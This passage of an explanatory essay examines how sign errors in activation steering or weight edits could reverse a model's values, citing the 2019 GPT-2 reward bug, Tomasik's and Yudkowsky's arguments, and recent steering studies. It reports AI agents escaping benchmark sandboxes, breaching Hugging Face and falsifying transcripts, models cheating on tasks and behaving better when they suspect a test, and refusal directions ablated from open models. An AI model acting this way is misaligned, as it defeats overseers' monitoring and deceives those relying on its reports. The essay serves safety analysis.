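A permanent weight edit that acts as a fixed added vector pushes the model in the same way as activation steering. Like the reward bug, it persists. Everyone who copies the model copies the error, and nothing in the software that runs the model shows that an edit exists. A team with an exact record of the change could reverse it without a saved copy of the earlier weights, unless the edit had erased information, as directional ablation does. If someone has fine-tuned the model since, reversing the edit might not restore the original behavior, because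 the later training may have adapted to it. But the edit doesn't grow by itself. It would be more like the 2019 bug if a program had searched for it using a score with the wrong sign, because the search would then have selected the most harmful version it could find.

### Would an Andon cord have helped?

After the incident, Ziegler and colleagues suggested letting any labeler stop a training run, just as workers on a Toyota assembly line can pull the Andon cord to stop production when they see a fault.

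This assumes that labelers were seeing new text from GPT-2 while the researchers slept, as they did in experiments that collected labels throughout training. OpenAI says labels in those experiments typically came back about 30 minutes after GPT-2 wrote a sample, so a labeler might have caught the problem long before morning. Ziegler and colleagues had already made the system pause whenever it had too few labels to continue. The main thing missing was a way for a labeler to trigger the pause.

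Without a cord to stop the run, the labelers could correct GPT-2's behavior only through their ratings, and the bug had reversed the effect of those ratings. Careful labeling could therefore have made things worse. If the reward model kept learning from new judgments, each low rating for explicit text would have lowered that text's predicted reward, and the flipped sign would have turned this into stronger encouragement to produce such text. A cord would have worked because stopping a run doesn't depend on the sign of the reward.

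The same idea works well for activation steering, because users or testers who notice a problem can have the vector removed immediately. It would be less useful for preventative steering, where the error stays hidden until someone removes the vector. For a cord to help there, the team would have to pause training periodically, remove the vector, and show people what the model writes without it.

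## Could reversed values do more harm than an ordinary alignment failure?

An alignment failure happens when an AI pursues something other than what its makers intended. In the standard thought experiment, an AI's only goal is to make paperclips, and it kills everyone because people are in the way or are made of useful material. It has no reason to cause suffering for its own sake. An AI that represented human values accurately and pursued their reverse would have such a reason, because those values rank extreme suffering near the bottom.

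### The near-miss argument

Brian Tomasik argues on the website Reducing Suffering that designers become more likely to get an AI's goals almost right as they move those goals away from making paperclips and toward what people care about. He calls the result a near miss and gives two hypothetical examples.

In SignFlip, an AI has a perfect representation of human values, V, and is told to maximize it. A cosmic ray or a programmer's mistake changes V to −V, and the AI then causes the worst outcome it can. This outcome is worse the more precisely people specified V. In MisconfiguredMinds, people ask for as many happy creatures as possible, but the AI's idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it creates vast numbers of minds with severe mental illness. Tomasik expects far less suffering per mind in this case than in SignFlip, because the AI isn't trying to cause suffering.

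A nearly correct message can be worse than nonsense. In 2016, an aide on Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign meant to warn a colleague that an email was illegitimate but typed "legitimate", and hackers got into the account. Tomasik points out that gibberish would have done no harm. Gibberish would also have been harmless in the case of the 2019 GPT-2 bug, which was memorable because the model's text stayed fluent.

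Whether a reversal is disastrous also depends on how much worse things could get. If a goal is to create something rare, such as paperclips, reversing it does little harm because there are few to lose. Reversing a goal to minimize suffering could do much more harm, because there could be far more suffering than there will be by default. Tomasik supposes that the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering it could. If an AI told to minimize suffering removes all of it when the sign is right and creates the maximum when the sign is wrong, the expected suffering is p times the maximum, where p is the chance of a wrong sign. Building the AI therefore increases expected suffering whenever p is above one in a million. Tomasik calls this calculation simplistic and has no settled view on whether concern for suffering is harmful overall.

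The same arithmetic applies to a steering vector. Luikham's fabrication scores were 6.2 without steering, 1.3 with the right sign and 84.8 with the wrong one. If p is the probability of getting the sign wrong, the expected score with steering is 1.3(1 − p) + 84.8p, which exceeds 6.2 once p is above about 6%. A team that gets the sign wrong more often than that would do better not to steer the model.

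Tomasik also doubts that near misses are worse than other failures overall. A slightly misaligned AI might retain enough human values to avoid creating the worst agony, while a paperclip maximizer would have no inhibition against simulating creatures in agony if that were useful. And an AI with a distorted idea of sentience might create fewer sentient beings than an aligned one. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017) argues that suffering on an astronomical scale is a risk comparable to extinction in severity and probability. This comparison covers every route to such suffering, so it doesn't show how much sign errors add to the risk.

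Another objection is that no two people share exactly the same values, so we are all near misses to one another, yet we mostly get along. Tomasik answers that human brains are very similar and that basic instincts rule out the worst kinds of drift, while an AI's design might not. This contrast is less clear for a language model trained on human writing, which may absorb some of the same inhibitions but also human cruelty.

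### Goals that are safe to reverse

Designers could try to avoid goals that are dangerous to reverse. In *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky calls an outcome hyperexistential if it is worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. He wants any AI's design to be far from a design that would produce such an outcome. An AI that maximizes a value function V doesn't meet this standard, because flipping one sign would make it maximize −V. Extortionists could also exploit such an AI, since the most effective threat against it is to bring about the minimum of V.

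Yudkowsky considers a patch, which is to give the AI the goal U = V + W, where W treats some harmless event as the worst thing that could happen. The event might be the existence of paper with a certain string of characters on it. A reversed AI would then fill the universe with paper. Invented numbers show how this works, and also a case in which it doesn't:

| Outcome | V | W | Correct goal, V + W | All reversed, −V − W | Only V reversed, −V + W |
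|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People flourish | 100 | 0 | 100 | −100 | −100 |
| Only paper | 0 | −5,000 | −5,000 | 5,000 | −5,000 |
| Universal torment | −1,000 | 0 | −1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

With the correct goal, the AI chooses flourishing. If a bug reverses all of U, it chooses paper. But if the bug reverses V before the code adds W, the AI chooses torment despite the patch.

Yudkowsky rejects the patch for a different reason. The AI would see that nobody would make such paper unless its own goals singled the paper out, so it would leave W out of any successor it built. W could instead penalize something that would happen at least once anyway, which would give the AI a lasting reason to keep W. Designers would then have to make W weak enough that the AI didn't neglect V.

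Stuart Armstrong has suggested guarding against a flipped sign by multiplying the AI's utility function, U, by a second term instead of adding one. Let U range from 0 to 1, and let X be a trivial feature of the world that the AI can set to 1 or −1. An AI that maximizes XU sets X to 1 and pursues the best world. If a bug changes the goal to −XU, the AI sets X to −1 and pursues the same world, because the two minus signs cancel. This doesn't help if someone swaps the labels on good and bad outcomes during training, which is one of the more likely causes of a reversed steering vector. The swap replaces U with 1 − U, which is still between 0 and 1, so the AI leaves X at 1 and pursues the worst world.

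Yudkowsky's preferred remedy is never to give an early AI a complete representation of human values, especially of the things people consider worse than death. The AI would do limited tasks and avoid every side effect its operators hadn't approved. Human labelers could mark death and everything worse with the same label, "bad". If the AI's goal were then reversed, it wouldn't have the information to identify anything worse than paperclips. Tomasik notes, half in jest, that a morality that counts only happiness would have the same advantage, because the worst outcome under it is a universe without happiness rather than one full of pain.

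If a team steering a model toward kindness contrasts kindness with indifference instead of cruelty, a sign error should do less harm. The altruism vectors used a similar contrast, between generosity and self-interest.

However, the full remedy is hard to apply to language models, which learn about torture and cruelty from ordinary text. Removing that knowledge afterward may not work either. Shone and Dunlap tested methods for making models forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and most appeared to hide it rather than remove it. But being able to describe cruelty doesn't give a model the goal of being cruel. Yudkowsky was writing about an AI with an explicit value function, and nobody has found a single variable in a language model that sets the sign of everything it favors.

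Yudkowsky accepts that designers can't keep an AI far from designs that would cause an ordinary catastrophe, since any AI powerful enough to save the world is close in design to one that could destroy it. But fates worse than death are a much narrower set of outcomes, so it should be more feasible to avoid them by a wide margin.

### What would have to go wrong?

A reversed representation edit could lead to something like SignFlip only if all of these were true:

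- One direction carries the value.
- Reversing it produces a coherent opposite.
- The system plans and acts on that opposite.
- The edit stays in place.
- Other safeguards fail.
- Nobody notices in time.

If the six were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of all six would be one in a million. At 50% each, it would be one in 64. But they aren't independent, because a careless team is more likely both to make a sign error and to miss it.

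Researchers have found directions for honesty, refusal and some broader traits such as evil, but not a single direction for human values as a whole. Reversing the honesty direction may shift other behaviors, but it doesn't reverse everything a model favors. Shone and Dunlap found that facts are spread out, in that making a model get one fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons. This is only weak evidence against a single direction for values, because one direction in the residual stream can combine the output of many neurons.

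Reversed honesty vectors have produced fluent lies, and evil vectors have produced malicious text at moderate strengths. But a complete reversal would arguably be less dangerous than it sounds, because a system that plans has to judge intermediate steps as well as final outcomes. If the same direction marks both as good, reversing it makes the system reject sensible plans and become ineffective. With a reversed preference vector, Gemma turned down harmless requests instead of pursuing cruel ones, which is consistent with this argument. A narrower edit, however, could leave planning intact.

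Steering can change what a model plans to write. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Opus 4.6 as it completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". They trained one network to describe activations in words and another to turn the words back into activations. At the line break, the description already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese", converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. With strong enough steering, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. This worked about half the time, and some results were muddled, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

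*Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes Anthropic's tests for harmful actions by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model took no misaligned action in 100 scenarios designed to tempt it, but it usually said that it suspected a test. Anthropic then steered it away from directions that seemed to represent this suspicion. The rate of misaligned actions was then between 0% and 5% in most settings and 8% or 9% at worst, while steering with random directions caused no such increase. So steering can change what a leading model does as well as what it writes. But the vectors represented awareness of a test rather than a value, and even the worst result was no worse than the previous model's rate of about 11%. In the study of risk-taking described earlier, vectors made from descriptions of a trait changed how models described themselves but not what they chose.

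A team can stop adding a reversed vector at any time, but the line in a configuration file that applies it can go unnoticed for months. If the edit is in the weights of an open-weight model, its maker can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Henry, OpenAI said its system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but the system wasn't running. Investigators also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts evaluated. Nothing suggests that a sign error was involved, but the incident shows that a working safeguard may not be running when it is needed, and that models can tamper with safeguards that rely on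 what they write. A reversed honesty edit would worsen the second problem, particularly if a company used copies of the edited model to monitor one another.

If a programmer reverses the goal before training starts, the system will probably learn nothing useful or misbehave while it is still too weak to hide it, which gives people a chance to notice the error in time. This is much less reassuring for steering, because researchers usually edit a model that is already capable, and such a model might behave well in tests and badly elsewhere.

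There are early signs that testing is becoming less reliable. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that could be solved by cheating. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. These results are tentative because they come from one environment and a couple of days' work. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43% of audit transcripts for the related model Mythos 5.2 received a high score for treating the situation as a test and letting that influence a real choice, compared with 32% for Opus 5. cheema also criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behavior.

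A reversed model would not necessarily conceal the reversal. A fixed honesty vector changes how the model answers, so a set of factual questions would reveal the problem unless the model also recognizes the test and adapts to it.

### Comparing the two risks

People already take ordinary alignment failure seriously. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, cited in *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026), between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on the wording of the question. Critics have said the survey's framing encouraged alarm. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

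Complete reversal requires more things to go wrong than an ordinary alignment failure does, so the case for worrying about it depends on how much worse it would be. If ordinary failure had a 5% chance and complete reversal a one-in-a-million chance, reversal would have to be 50,000 times as bad to contribute the same expected harm. If ordinary failure means extinction, whether anything could be that much worse is an ethical question. Someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering may say yes, while someone who thinks the greatest loss is the absence of a good future may not.

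A partial reversal would do less damage but require far fewer conditions. Suppose a chatbot answers a million factual questions a day, and a reversed honesty vector raises its rate of false answers from 1% to 50%. If the company takes three days to notice, users get about 1.5 million extra false answers. That would be a serious product failure, and it could happen even if the model didn't plan anything or represent human values as a whole.

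### Who edits representations today?

Most documented use is in research and in audits before release. Besides the tests on Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic used the networks that turn activations into words in its audit of Opus 4.6. Their output helped explain why early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The model persistently represented the user's first language as Russian. This helped Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. In a separate toy experiment, they edited a description to change which responses Opus 4.6 predicted would earn a reward.

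A sign error in an audit doesn't directly harm users, but it can make a model look safer than it is. If Anthropic's researchers had steered Sonnet 4.5 toward suspecting that it was being tested, instead of away from that suspicion, the model would presumably have kept behaving well. They would then have reported no misaligned actions and wrongly concluded that awareness of the test made no difference.

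Anthropic's current priorities also focus more on reading activations than on changing them. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) lists monitoring for misalignment that models don't put into words, and tracing the causes of unwanted behavior. Anthropic's undated *Interpretability info sheet* describes more precise control of outputs for business customers as a possible result of research.

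There is little public evidence that companies serve customers models with a value vector permanently added. The best-known public case was a demonstration in May 2024, when Anthropic let people talk for a day to a version of Claude with its Golden Gate Bridge feature turned up. Methods such as activation capping are meant for continuous use, and if companies adopted them, a sign error could reach users directly.

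Open-weight models are easier to edit because anyone can run them. Neuronpedia, a public website, lets visitors steer chat models with ready-made features or their own vectors, and set the strength. Hobbyists have also published many open-weight models from which they deliberately removed a safeguard, refusal, by ablating its direction in the weights. These permanent representation edits are in general use, but sign errors don't affect them because ablating a vector has the same effect whichever sign it has.

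### Does interpretability make a reversal more likely?

Interpretability, the study of what networks compute internally, can help auditors detect a reversed edit. Shone and Dunlap helped an auditor find hidden behaviors from a fine-tuned model's weights by comparing each neuron with its counterpart in the original model. Similar comparisons might expose a reversed weight edit that behavioral tests had missed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an automated auditor descriptions of a deliberately misaligned model's activations, and it found the cause of the misalignment more effectively than auditors without them. The descriptions sometimes contained false details, so the researchers looked for themes that recurred across neighboring tokens.

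Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, whom Henry quotes, thinks that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment but that failing to find any "tells us little". Checking the sign of a known edit is easier because the auditor knows which vector to examine and what it should do. But the result may still depend on context. Henry mentions a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to represent one simple concept until researchers tried a different dataset.

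Knowing the vector for a value also makes the value easier to reverse. Yudkowsky warns that identifying a bad outcome to a system can bring it closer to producing that outcome, and an evil vector made for subtraction is a practical example. A typing mistake could add the vector instead and push the model toward evil, which could not have happened before anyone had found the vector. Better methods also make steering less work. Shone and Dunlap found that the output vectors of individual neurons, which need no training, steer about as well as trained methods do. People also share ready-made vectors, and *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* shows that someone can tamper with them.

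Interpretability probably adds less to the risk of deliberate misuse than it seems to, because someone who can edit a model's weights can usually also fine-tune it to lie. Accidents are different, because leaving out a minus sign could make a safety measure push the model toward lying without anyone intending it. A laboratory could prevent some of these accidents by publishing each vector with a few labeled texts that establish its sign. Those texts would also show a malicious user which way to push, but that user could find out just as easily by trying both directions.
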